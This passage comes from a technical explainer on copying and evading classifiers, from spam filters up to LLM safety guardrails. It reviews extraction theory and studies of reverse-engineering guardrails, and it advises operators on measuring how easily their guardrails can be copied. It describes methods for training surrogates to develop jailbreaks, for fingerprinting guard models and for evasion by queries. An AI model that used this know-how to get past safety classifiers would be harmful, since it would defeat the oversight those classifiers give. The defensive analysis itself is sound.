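| Logistic, several classes | 260 (full agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |
| Support-vector machine with a curved boundary | No scores to use | 2,050 (over 99%) |

Copying was still possible with the scores hidden, but it took about 20 to 100 times as many queries. For the neural networks, choosing queries near the surrogate's boundary was hardly better than choosing them at random, at least with the numbers of queries tested.

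### The cheapest message that gets through

A spammer usually wants to get his message past the filter with as few changes as possible, not to copy the filter. In Lowd and Meek's mathematical version of this problem, the attacker starts with an ideal message, an example that the filter flags and an example that it lets through. Every change to the ideal message carries a penalty, and the attacker wants the version that passes with the smallest total penalty. An attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers involved.

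"Adversarial Learning" (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proves that an efficient attack on a linear filter with continuous features can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, for any ε above zero. The proof uses the ratio of each feature's weight to the cost of changing it. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 3 and costs 3 to tone down, because the prize is what the spammer is advertising, while "free" has a weight of 2 and costs 1. Toning down "free" lowers the score by 2 per unit of cost, and toning down "prize" lowers it by only 1. Changing only the feature with the highest ratio always gives the lowest cost.

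To find a feature that affects the verdict, the attacker starts with the flagged example and changes its features, one at a time, to the values in the example that passed, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight. A binary search along each of the other features then gives its weight relative to this one.

This doesn't work when a word can only be present or absent, because the attacker can't reduce "free" by just the right amount. It can even be hard to tell whether a word matters. If the four-word filter also included "regards" with a weight of −0.5, that word would change the verdict only when the weights of the other words in the message added up to exactly 4. With many words and large weights, checking whether any combination adds up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem. Lowd and Meek used it to prove that determining whether a word matters is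 NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

If every change counts equally, an efficient attack can get a flagged message past the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with a version of the message that passes and repeatedly tries to undo a change or replace two changes with a different one. It stops when every such step would get the message flagged.

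The attack cannot stop at nine changes if four different ones would have been enough. No eight of the nine can be enough, or the attacker could have undone the other one. If eight of them are divided into four pairs, the pairs together fall short of the required drop in score, so at least one pair contributes less than a quarter of it. The best of the four alternative changes contributes at least a quarter, so the attacker could replace that pair with this one change and still get the required drop.

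Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of the attack on two linear spam filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled, using almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker knew only a list of English words and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter and word list | Words changed (median) | Cost relative to the cheapest (median) | Queries (median) | Queries (maximum) |
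| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

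The attacker's messages came much closer to the minimum number of changes than the theorem guarantees, and never needed more than 1.5 times that minimum. With a list of 1,000 words instead of a longer one, the attacker needed roughly a tenth as many queries and only slightly more changes.

These results leave out the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. The researchers thought a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from different messages. They had also set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, which is much stricter than most people would accept, and they hadn't designed the attack to save queries.

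### Evasion without a copy

Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features involves learning the filter's weights. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can skip this step, and that doing so also works for many curved boundaries. They studied classifiers whose flagged or allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear filters and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere of normal behaviour.

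Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker wants to know whether any change of size up to C would get a message through, where size is the total change across all features. With 20 features, 40 queries are enough, each moving one feature up or down by C. If the filter flags all 40, convexity guarantees that it also flags every smaller change and every combination of changes that adds up to C. If one of the 40 passes, the attacker has a message that works and can look for a smaller change. The attacker then does a binary search on C to narrow down the smallest change that gets through.

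If an attacker knows that the size of the smallest change that evades the classifier is between 1 and 1,000, and wants to get within 10% of it, the search takes seven rounds and at most 280 queries. Nelson and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this with fewer than 20 queries.

For a linear filter, this takes no fewer queries than the 200 that give a rough copy, although the attacker can skip up to half of the 40 directions. The advantage comes when the boundary is curved. The number of queries needed to copy an arbitrary convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, while the number needed to find a way past it that changes the input only a little grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

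The number of queries needed depends on how the attacker measures the change to the original message. The 280 queries are enough if the attacker adds up the changes to each feature. If the attacker uses straight-line distance instead, the lower bound that Nelson and colleagues prove comes to about 7 million queries for the same 20 features and 10% margin. When the allowed region is the convex one, their method for summed changes needs queries that grow with about the fifth power of the number of features, and 20^5 is 3.2 million before any constant factors. Attacks of this kind are efficient in theory but would fail against a service that limits queries.

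A rough copy of the boundary can also be enough for evasion. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) attacked classifiers on ten datasets using only accept/reject answers. On average, more than 95% of their attack inputs got through, and they argue that a linear approximation of a curved boundary is good enough for a large campaign. But their attackers were free to generate any input that passed, which is easier than getting a particular advertisement through, as a spammer must.

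### If a classifier can be learned, it can be copied

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves a more general result about copying a classifier. If a defender can efficiently learn a good classifier from a certain family, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn to imitate it as accurately as they like. In the proof, the attacker runs the defender's learning algorithm with the deployed classifier's verdicts as labels. This algorithm finds a nearly optimal classifier in the family for any set of labelled data. The deployed classifier is in the family and fits the attacker's labels perfectly, so the algorithm finds something close to it.

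They tested this on spam classifiers trained on emails from the company Enron. The copies were much better for support-vector machines than for naive Bayes, which the researchers put down to the former being the better learning algorithm. An algorithm that helps the defender find a good classifier also helps the attacker copy it. (They extend the theorem to randomised classifiers, which a later section covers.)

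The theorem promises a copy that agrees with the original on average, over the same kind of inputs that the defender trained on. For a finite family of N classifiers, a standard result in learning theory says that this many random examples are enough:

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the copy may be wrong, and δ is the chance that the attacker gets a worse copy than that. For the 20-feature filter, with N at about 2^200, ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 14,000 examples, while the outsider who chose each query needed only about 200.

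An average error of 1% is also useless against a guardrail that refuses 0.05% of traffic, since a copy that never refuses anything would be wrong only 0.05% of the time. By the formula, about 2.8 million random examples are enough to cut the copy's error to a tenth of the refusal rate, or 0.005%, though fewer may do. Even then, the copy could be wrong about the unusual inputs that an attacker cares about most.

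Vorobeychik and Li conclude that reverse engineering is "easy in practice". Their theorem supports this only for families of classifiers that have an efficient learning algorithm, and nobody has proved that large neural networks have one. Companies still train good neural classifiers, so an attacker with similar data and computing power can probably train a good imitation. The theorem doesn't establish how many queries that takes.

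### Neural networks

Training a surrogate never exactly reproduces a neural network. According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), even tiny random variations in a graphics processor's calculations make two training runs produce different networks. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) mentions an experiment in which the attacker had all the original's training data and settings, but the best surrogate reached a fidelity of only 93.4%.

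Cryptographers have tried to calculate the weights directly. Their attacks work on ReLU networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Such a network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches. An attacker uses binary searches to find points on the boundary, looks for the bends, and groups those that belong to the same neuron. This reveals the neuron's weights except for their scale and overall sign. The attacker then works out the sign, which determines the side of the bend on which the neuron is active, and moves on to the next layer.

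With exact scores, the 2019 paper's direct extraction produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test sample. Extraction is much harder with labels alone. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first label-only attack and reported that it took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but its method for finding the signs takes exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) replaced that method with one that takes polynomial time.

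*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then pointed out that some neurons are almost always active. To learn such a neuron's weights, the attacker has to see it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) adds that sign errors in deep layers can also make the whole attack exponential.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the first complete attack of this kind on trained deep networks, using only labels. They find the signs from boundary points the attacker has collected, so this step needs no further queries. The networks classified small images of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. But those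 inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't show how often the copies and originals would agree on real images.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can send any list of real numbers as input. Binary search along a bend requires very precise inputs. An attacker who can only send text can't meet these conditions.

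### Why language is different

Two pieces of text, such as "prize" and "meeting", have no natural midpoint the way 0 and 1 do. An outsider can turn one message into another a word at a time and see when the verdict flips, but this locates the boundary only to the nearest word. Many of the messages in between are also gibberish, and a classifier's verdicts on gibberish poorly predict its verdicts on sentences people write.

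Most classifiers turn text into numbers, and a binary search over those numbers would make sense, but the outsider would need to find a text that produces the desired numbers. Nelson and colleagues say this is generally difficult and list it among the obstacles to using their attacks in practice.

Edits also have to preserve the meaning of the message. In the Hotmail experiment, the typical successful message had between 10 and 34 changed words. Spammers can often accept that, since an advertisement still works with twenty irrelevant words at the bottom, but that many changes may turn a question to a chatbot into a different question. The theorems also assume that the total damage from several edits is the sum of the damage from each, which is often false in language. Removing either of two words may do no harm, while removing both makes the sentence useless. And the attacker can't tell from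 a verdict of "allowed" whether the edited request still means the same thing until they see the main model's answer.

The third difference is that a modern safety classifier is far from linear. The effect of "make" depends on whether the next words are "a bomb" or "a cake". A linear filter with 20 words has 21 unknown numbers. If each pair of words can also have its own effect, there are 211, and if each group of three can too, there are 1,351. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the pairs alone number about 200 million. A rule with no structure would have a separate verdict for every possible message, and an outsider could learn it only by asking about each one. Classifiers can generalise from their training examples only because they have some structure. An outsider can exploit the same structure, but nobody can describe it well enough to put it into a formula for the number of queries.

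The probe in Anthropic's newest system is linear. An outsider can't set the main model's activations directly and never sees the probe's own output, so the toy filter's rate of ten queries per weight doesn't apply. At that rate, a probe with 190,000 weights would take 1.9 million queries.

### What the theory predicts for guardrails

The theory doesn't give an operator a safe number of queries to allow. The exponential lower bounds are worst-case results, which show that some classifier in a family is hard to copy or evade, but the one a company deploys may be much easier. The counting bound applies to every classifier, but it depends on how many candidates the outsider starts with. An outsider can rule out most candidates in advance using public rules, similar guard models and an ordinary language model's judgments of what sounds harmful. If a million plausible classifiers remain, the bound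 is only 20 answers.

Hiding scores should increase the number of queries needed to copy a classifier, but it won't prevent copying. Claude's refusals already come without a score, so its operator already has this protection, which increases the number of queries by a large constant factor at most.

The theory also gives a reason to test for copying and evasion separately. Nelson and colleagues found boundaries that are very hard to copy but can be evaded with fairly few queries, so an operator who finds that surrogates imitate the guardrail badly has learned little about how easily one bad request can get through. The evasion theorems count the queries needed to disguise a single message, so they don't cover universal jailbreaks, where one disguise works for many messages.

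Training a surrogate on the guardrail's answers carries over to language best, because it needs neither midpoints nor direct control of the features. Tramèr and colleagues saw this on a small scale when the service itself converted the inputs into features. The binary searches no longer worked, but active learning copied linear models about as accurately as before.

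## Measuring how closely a guardrail can be copied

The operator of a particular guardrail can measure how many answers an outsider would need to copy it, though no formula gives that number. The operator trains surrogate models on the classifier's answers, as an outsider would, and checks how well they predict the classifier's verdicts on new inputs.

### The operator's own test

The operator collects a large pool of inputs that an outsider might plausibly send and runs the classifier on all of them. The operator sets some of the results aside for scoring and trains surrogates on growing numbers of the remaining answers, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Plotting fidelity against the number of answers shows how fast the surrogates improve and where they level off. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a survey that covers extraction, recommends such curves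 because a final score alone may not show whether a method saves ten queries or millions.

The four-word spam filter is simple enough to calculate such a curve by hand. It flags four kinds of message. Suppose messages with "prize" and "click" make up 0.5% of traffic, those with "free" and "prize" 0.3%, those with all three of these words 0.15%, and those that also contain "meeting" 0.05%. The filter then flags 1% of traffic. An outsider watches its verdicts on random messages and predicts a flag only for kinds that they have already seen it flag. On average, this gives:

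| Random answers seen | Overall agreement | Flagged messages predicted | Chance of having seen the rarest flagged kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 30% | 5% |
| 300 | 99.6% | 63% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 78% |

Overall agreement barely changes, while the share of flags that the outsider can predict rises from none to nearly all. The curve also depends on how the outsider picks messages. Someone who sends one message of each kind learns the whole filter in 16 queries, so a curve based on random traffic can badly underestimate how quickly a deliberate prober learns it. The operator should draw a second curve for surrogates trained on deliberately chosen queries.

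Both curves should start from a surrogate trained only on public material, since that is all an outsider has before the first query. The operator should also repeat each measurement, because a surrogate's quality depends partly on which examples it was trained on. *DualCF* (2022) averages 100 runs for each number of queries and reports how much the results vary. Fine-tuning a language model 100 times per point would be very expensive, but even five runs would show whether a small rise in the curve is likely to be due to chance.

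*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* notes that even an attacker with all of a model's training data can fail to copy it exactly. An operator can estimate how close a copy of its classifier could get by retraining the classifier with a different random seed and comparing the two versions. If they agree on only 90% of the flagged inputs, a surrogate that predicts 88% of them is about as good as a retrained original.

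### Choosing the measure

Fidelity is different from accuracy. The spam filter wrongly flags the colleague's message about the raffle prize, so a surrogate that lets it through is more accurate here but less faithful to the filter. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* links accuracy to attackers who want to steal a useful model, and fidelity to those who want to study the original before attacking it. The second group needs a copy that reproduces the original's mistakes.

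Plain fidelity, already a poor guide when flags are rare, can even rank surrogates in the wrong order. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 10,000 messages, and the operator tests three surrogates (with invented results):

| Surrogate | Flagged messages predicted (of 100) | Allowed messages wrongly predicted as flagged (of 9,900) | Overall agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
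| Cautious | 60 | 40 | 99.2% | 0.60 |
| Broad | 90 | 150 | 98.4% | 0.52 |

The broad surrogate has the lowest overall agreement of the three, even though it predicts 90% of the filter's flags and the surrogate in the top row predicts none. The share of flags a surrogate predicts is its recall. Recall alone isn't enough either, because a surrogate that flags everything has 100% recall.

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

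kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The filter and the cautious surrogate each flag 1% of messages. If their decisions were unrelated, both would flag 0.01% of messages and both would allow 98.01%, so they would agree 98.02% of the time. They actually agree 99.2% of the time, so kappa is (0.992 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.60. A surrogate that never flags anything has a kappa of zero. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) uses kappa to check how well automated judges agree, and describes it as more reliable than plain accuracy when one class is rare.

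But kappa also depends on how rare the class is. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that kappa is not robust to imbalance, and *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) calls imbalance "severe" once a class makes up 1% or less of the data. The broad surrogate's kappa is 0.52 when the filter flags 1% of messages. With the surrogate behaving in the same way, kappa would be 0.88 on a test set where half the messages are flagged, and about 0.055 at the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest system. An operator should therefore always report kappa together with the mix of inputs and the two error rates, so that anyone can recalculate it for a different mix.

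These measures give the operator little information about the boundary itself, because few ordinary inputs lie near it. According to the survey of explainable AI, a copy can do well on ordinary test data and still miss whole parts of the original, so it is better to add test points spread evenly over all possible inputs. That works less well for text, because most random strings are gibberish. The operator can do better by using the scores it can see to pick inputs that fall just above or just below the threshold.

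Suppose a surrogate of the four-word filter has every weight right except that of "click", which it sets at 2 instead of 1. It agrees with the filter on 15 of the 16 kinds of message. The exception is a message with "free" and "click" but neither other word, which scores 3 on the filter and 4 on the surrogate. Among the five kinds that score 3 or 4 on the filter, the surrogate agrees on only four. A spammer who trusted it would discard a message that the filter lets through. A surrogate with high recall but poor agreement near the boundary can reproduce which subjects the classifier blocks, but not where it draws the line within them.

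### Whose refusals the surrogate learns

An operator can train surrogates on its classifier's verdicts, but an outsider often sees only that the system refused, and some refusals come from the main model instead of the classifier. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the classifier's blocks and the model's refusals separately. They put WildGuard in front of two open models and sent sets of 100 disguised harmful requests. Each time WildGuard blocked a request, it replaced the answer with a fixed message, so the researchers could count its blocks exactly.

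WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests in each set, and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. A surrogate trained on all the refusals would have copied the models' behavior more than WildGuard's.

In a far more extreme case, the same model received harmful text as images behind two different guards. With a text-only guard, the system refused 91 of 100 requests, but the guard produced none of those refusals. The system refused all 100 when the guard could also read images, and that guard produced 99 of the refusals. The two systems look almost equally strict from outside, but a surrogate of the first would contain nothing of its guard.

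Zhang and colleagues also found that WildGuard's share rose to 99% when they gave it the plain request behind the disguised one. A deployed guard never receives that plain request, so an operator that labels cleaned-up versions of its test prompts would measure how easy it is to copy a classifier other than the one it runs.

The operator can train one set of surrogates on the classifier's verdicts and another on the refusals that users see. The gap between the two curves measures how much the main model's refusals obscure the classifier. This probably offers little protection. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) worked from outside the system and distinguished guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98% on prompts they hadn't used before. Mindgard, the security company that did the study with Lancaster University, reports in its summary, also titled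 *Behind the Refusal* (2026), that 40 prompts were enough to detect whether a system had a guardrail. The method detected the guardrail in all 162 systems that had one.

The researchers built the 162 systems themselves by combining nine guardrails, six ways of returning a block and three language models, so the perfect score may not carry over to a product that announces its blocks in some other way. A language model that only read the responses detected guardrails with 86% accuracy, but it also wrongly reported a guardrail in a third of the unprotected controls. Some operators, such as Anthropic, already tell developers when a refusal comes from a classifier.

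### An $85 copy of ChatGPT's guardrail?

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* as the first study of copying guardrails from outside. They targeted three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, as the surrogate. Their prompts came from two public datasets, one of jailbreaks (3,600 for training and 400 for testing) and one of prompt injections (4,200 and 800). In the main version of the attack, the commercial system rated the surrogate's answers, and the researchers trained the surrogate to get better ratings. They also generated new training prompts from those on which the surrogate and the commercial system differed most.

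The researchers report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees. They calculated this rate from single-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, so it doesn't mean the surrogate predicts 92% of ChatGPT's blocks. After training on the jailbreak data, the surrogates' F1 scores on these questions ranged from 0.930 for DeepSeek to 0.951 for ChatGPT.

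A score of 0.93 is hard to interpret without knowing how Llama 3.1 8B would have scored before the attack, because chatbots trained on similar text probably give many of the same answers to value questions. Two chatbots can also agree that honesty matters more than loyalty and still respond differently to a question about pesticides.

The study's toxicity scores more closely reflect what a guardrail does. Llama Guard rated the commercial systems' and surrogates' answers to the test prompts, and lower scores mean less harmful answers. The rival surrogates in the last column come from two older extraction methods that Yao and colleagues adapted for comparison.

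| System and test prompts | Original | Main surrogate | Best rival surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, jailbreaks | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3, jailbreaks | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.287 |
| ChatGPT, injections | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.263 |
| DeepSeek, injections | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3, injections | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.264 |

On the jailbreak prompts, the surrogate of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT itself, so it must have given harmful answers to many prompts that ChatGPT handled safely. The surrogates came closer to the originals on the injection prompts, partly because the originals did worse there. The main method beat its rivals in five of the six rows, though often by very little.

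Even identical toxicity scores wouldn't show that the surrogate had copied the guardrail. Two spam filters could each flag 1% of messages without ever flagging the same one. When GPT-4o rated the answers to the injection prompts, the surrogate scored 0.470 and ChatGPT 0.528, so by GPT-4o's ratings the copy was safer than the original. A measure of how closely the surrogate matches ChatGPT should still count that difference against it.

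The paper has the same problem with "learning progress", a measure that compares average toxicity before and after training. The researchers report that it reached 1.0 for ChatGPT after 600 training steps on injection data, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their printed formula is also inverted. If the original scores 0.10, the untrained model 0.30 and the surrogate 0.25, the surrogate has moved a quarter of the way from the untrained model's score to the original's, but the formula gives 4. Presumably they plotted the reciprocal.

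The most useful results come from a test of "harmlessness", which checked whether the surrogates could tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The surrogate of ChatGPT caught 85% of the malicious prompts in the jailbreak set, and 94% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. For example, it would get these percentages by flagging 170 of 200 malicious prompts and 10 of 200 harmless ones. That is a good result on a test with equal numbers of each, but at the same error rates, most of its flags would be wrong in traffic where only 1% of messages were malicious.

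The surrogate also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained it on injections and tested it on jailbreaks, it caught 71.5% of the malicious prompts instead of 85%. The test compared its flags with the datasets' labels, not with what ChatGPT did, so it measured accuracy rather than fidelity.

The study shows that a few dollars' worth of answers can push a small model somewhat towards ChatGPT's behaviour. That behaviour comes from the whole system, including the main model's own training, and a chatbot's opinion of an answer isn't its guardrail's score. To show that they had copied the guardrail, Yao and colleagues would have had to send ChatGPT new prompts, record which ones its guardrail blocked, and compare those blocks with the surrogate's predictions. They didn't do this, so the experiment's $85 cost isn't an estimate of what it would cost to copy the guardrail.

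*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) also suggests that a copy's general resemblance to the original is a poor guide to its safety behaviour. It describes a surrogate of the medical model Meditron-7B and concludes that a copy can closely follow the original's behaviour while differing on safety.

### Copies made with the weights

Attackers who have the model's weights have a much easier task. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) studied four open language models with no separate guardrail. It argues that safety training creates a kind of classifier inside the model, which determines whether the model refuses. The researchers copied this classifier by keeping only the model's first layers and training a linear classifier on their output to predict the full model's refusals. With a fifth of the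 layers, the copies for all four models reached F1 scores above 80%.

F1 needs a baseline just as agreement does. One of the two test sets was a sample of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, half of them harmful. Llama 2 refused 707 of these, including 208 of the 500 harmless ones. A copy that always predicted "refuse" would score an F1 of 0.83 on this set without learning anything. For the other combinations of model and dataset, the same copy would score between 0.64 and 0.72, so a score above 0.80 there reflects some learning.

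The small copies were also less reliable outside their training data. A copy of Google's Gemma reached an F1 of 0.9 with about a fifth of the layers when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, but needed about half when they came from different ones. Copies had even more trouble matching the full model on prompts that the researchers had altered to get past it. More than 90% of the prompts that fooled Llama 2 also fooled its copy, but only if the copy used more than half the layers. The researchers conclude that copies with less than half the model don't represent its safety classifier well. An operator who tested only ordinary prompts would have chosen a copy less than half that size.

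The researchers then used the copies to prepare attacks. Prompts they developed on half of Llama 2 succeeded against the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for prompts developed directly on the full model. Developing prompts on half the model also took less than half the computing time and memory.

This doesn't mean a copy is generally a better target than the original. Direct attacks already succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen 2.5 and 91% on Granite, so there was little room for improvement. The attack on the copy also had an easier goal, because it only had to change a classifier's verdict, while the direct attack tried to make the model begin its answer with a particular sentence. The researchers attribute much of the gain to this difference. They also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, whether or not it contained anything harmful.

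These results are best read as an upper bound on what an outsider with only yes/no answers could do with the same effort. Anyone with the weights can collect all the answers an outsider could get and can also read the model's internal activations, so the outsider should expect a worse copy. Fidelity can still exceed 80%. Someone with the weights can keep the whole model and have a perfect copy, and an outsider with a large surrogate and a great many answers might do better than one-fifth of Llama 2. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues leave the case without weights to future work.

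In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) give an idea of how few labels an insider needs to copy a guardrail. They had language models answer prompts from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and used Llama Guard 3 to label the results. For each dataset, they trained linear probes on the models' activations, using the labels for only 600 prompts. The probes predicted Llama Guard's labels on new prompts with an AUC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat.

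These scores don't measure how often a probe's verdicts would match Llama Guard's at a particular threshold. Still, an operator with access to activations could use such a probe as a quick first surrogate. If 600 labels are enough to predict most of the classifier's flags, the operator has good reason to run the full test.

### Identifying the guardrail instead of copying it

Copying may be unnecessary if the system uses a public guard model, because an outsider who finds out which one can download it. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could identify four open guardrails (WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard). For each guardrail, they generated 50 prompts that it wrongly flags and other guardrails accept. If a system refuses about as many of these prompts as the guardrail does on its own, it probably uses that guardrail.

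To calculate their "match score", the researchers divide the system's refusal rate on the test prompts by the guardrail's rate, cap the result at 1 and square it. If a guardrail refuses 90% of its test prompts, a system that refuses 81% of them scores (0.81 / 0.9)², or 0.81, and one that refuses 45% scores 0.25. The researchers count any score above 0.5 as a match.

The researchers built 11 systems around each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, ten with different guardrails and one with none. The test was right every time, whether the guardrail checked requests or answers. It was also right for all 36 systems in a further experiment that combined different guardrails, or none, at the two stages. It came closest to a mistake when a system with Llama Guard 3 checking its answers scored 0.44 on the prompts for Llama Guard 2.

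Yang and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. In a study from the same month, Hackett and Garraghan detected the presence of a guardrail and the kinds of content it blocks, but they did not identify the model behind it, so their study isn't a replication.

Fine-tuning a public guardrail doesn't necessarily hide it. Two versions of Aegis, which its developers made by fine-tuning the original Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the prompts for identifying Llama Guard. The researchers count these as correct identifications because they also aimed to recognise a guardrail's derivatives. But such a match is weak evidence that the two guardrails draw the same boundary, because fine-tuning may have moved it on the very subjects the operator cares about.

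The study didn't cover rule-based filters or chatbots instructed to act as moderators, and the researchers say that identifying a fully proprietary guardrail is a harder problem. An outsider can't download a classifier that its developer has never released, so recognising it would do little to help predict its verdicts. An operator that has adapted a public guard model is more exposed and should assume that outsiders can find out which model it used. Its test should include surrogates that start from that model, because their curve may begin far higher than that of a surrogate trained from a general language model.

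## What has been achieved against deployed classifiers

Outsiders have copied part of at least one commercial filter and used the copy against the original. Proofpoint Email Protection screens incoming mail for companies. In 2019, two security researchers noticed that it wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with these headers attached, so outsiders could read the scores.

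### The copy of Proofpoint's filter

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for building a "copy-cat model" of the filter from its scores. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes their method. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and trained a small neural network to predict one of the scores from the words in a message. That score ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages, so a single email could reveal up to about ten bits, compared with one for a yes/no answer. They then looked for the words that changed the copy's score most, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

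MITRE ATLAS counts this as bypassing the filter, but Proofpoint disputed how much it mattered. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and the engine behind it had no part in detecting viruses or malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient. The researchers clearly copied a score, but it's less certain that their emails would have reached a typical customer's inbox.

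The leak's entry in the public register of security flaws, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), lists the product as affected "through 2019-09-08", but Proofpoint's own notice says that all versions were affected. Proofpoint's remedies were settings for customers to change. It recommended rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reached a server that might return it, and said that customers could also remove the score header without making the filter any less effective.

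Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". It scored the flaw as causing a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so the rating counted the leak of information about the filter but not the emails that might get past it. An operator who rates a leak this way will probably underestimate it, because the researchers wanted the information to help them write emails that the filter would let through.

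MITRE ATLAS also describes a similar attack on an antivirus product from Kaspersky. Researchers labelled a collection of clean and malicious files with the product's predictions and trained a surrogate on them. They used the surrogate to alter malicious files, and most of the altered files got past the real detector. Part of the product ran on the customer's computer, so the researchers, unlike chatbot users, could take it apart and find out which features of a file the detector used.

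### Anthropic's paid attackers

Anthropic has tested its classifiers by paying people to get past them. Sharma and colleagues report that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking the early prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and none found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic put a system guarding against chemical weapons questions online for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

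Cunningham and colleagues then ran separate campaigns against the four systems they built. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from their counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% range | Reported time to find |
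| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 30 hours, for the only one |

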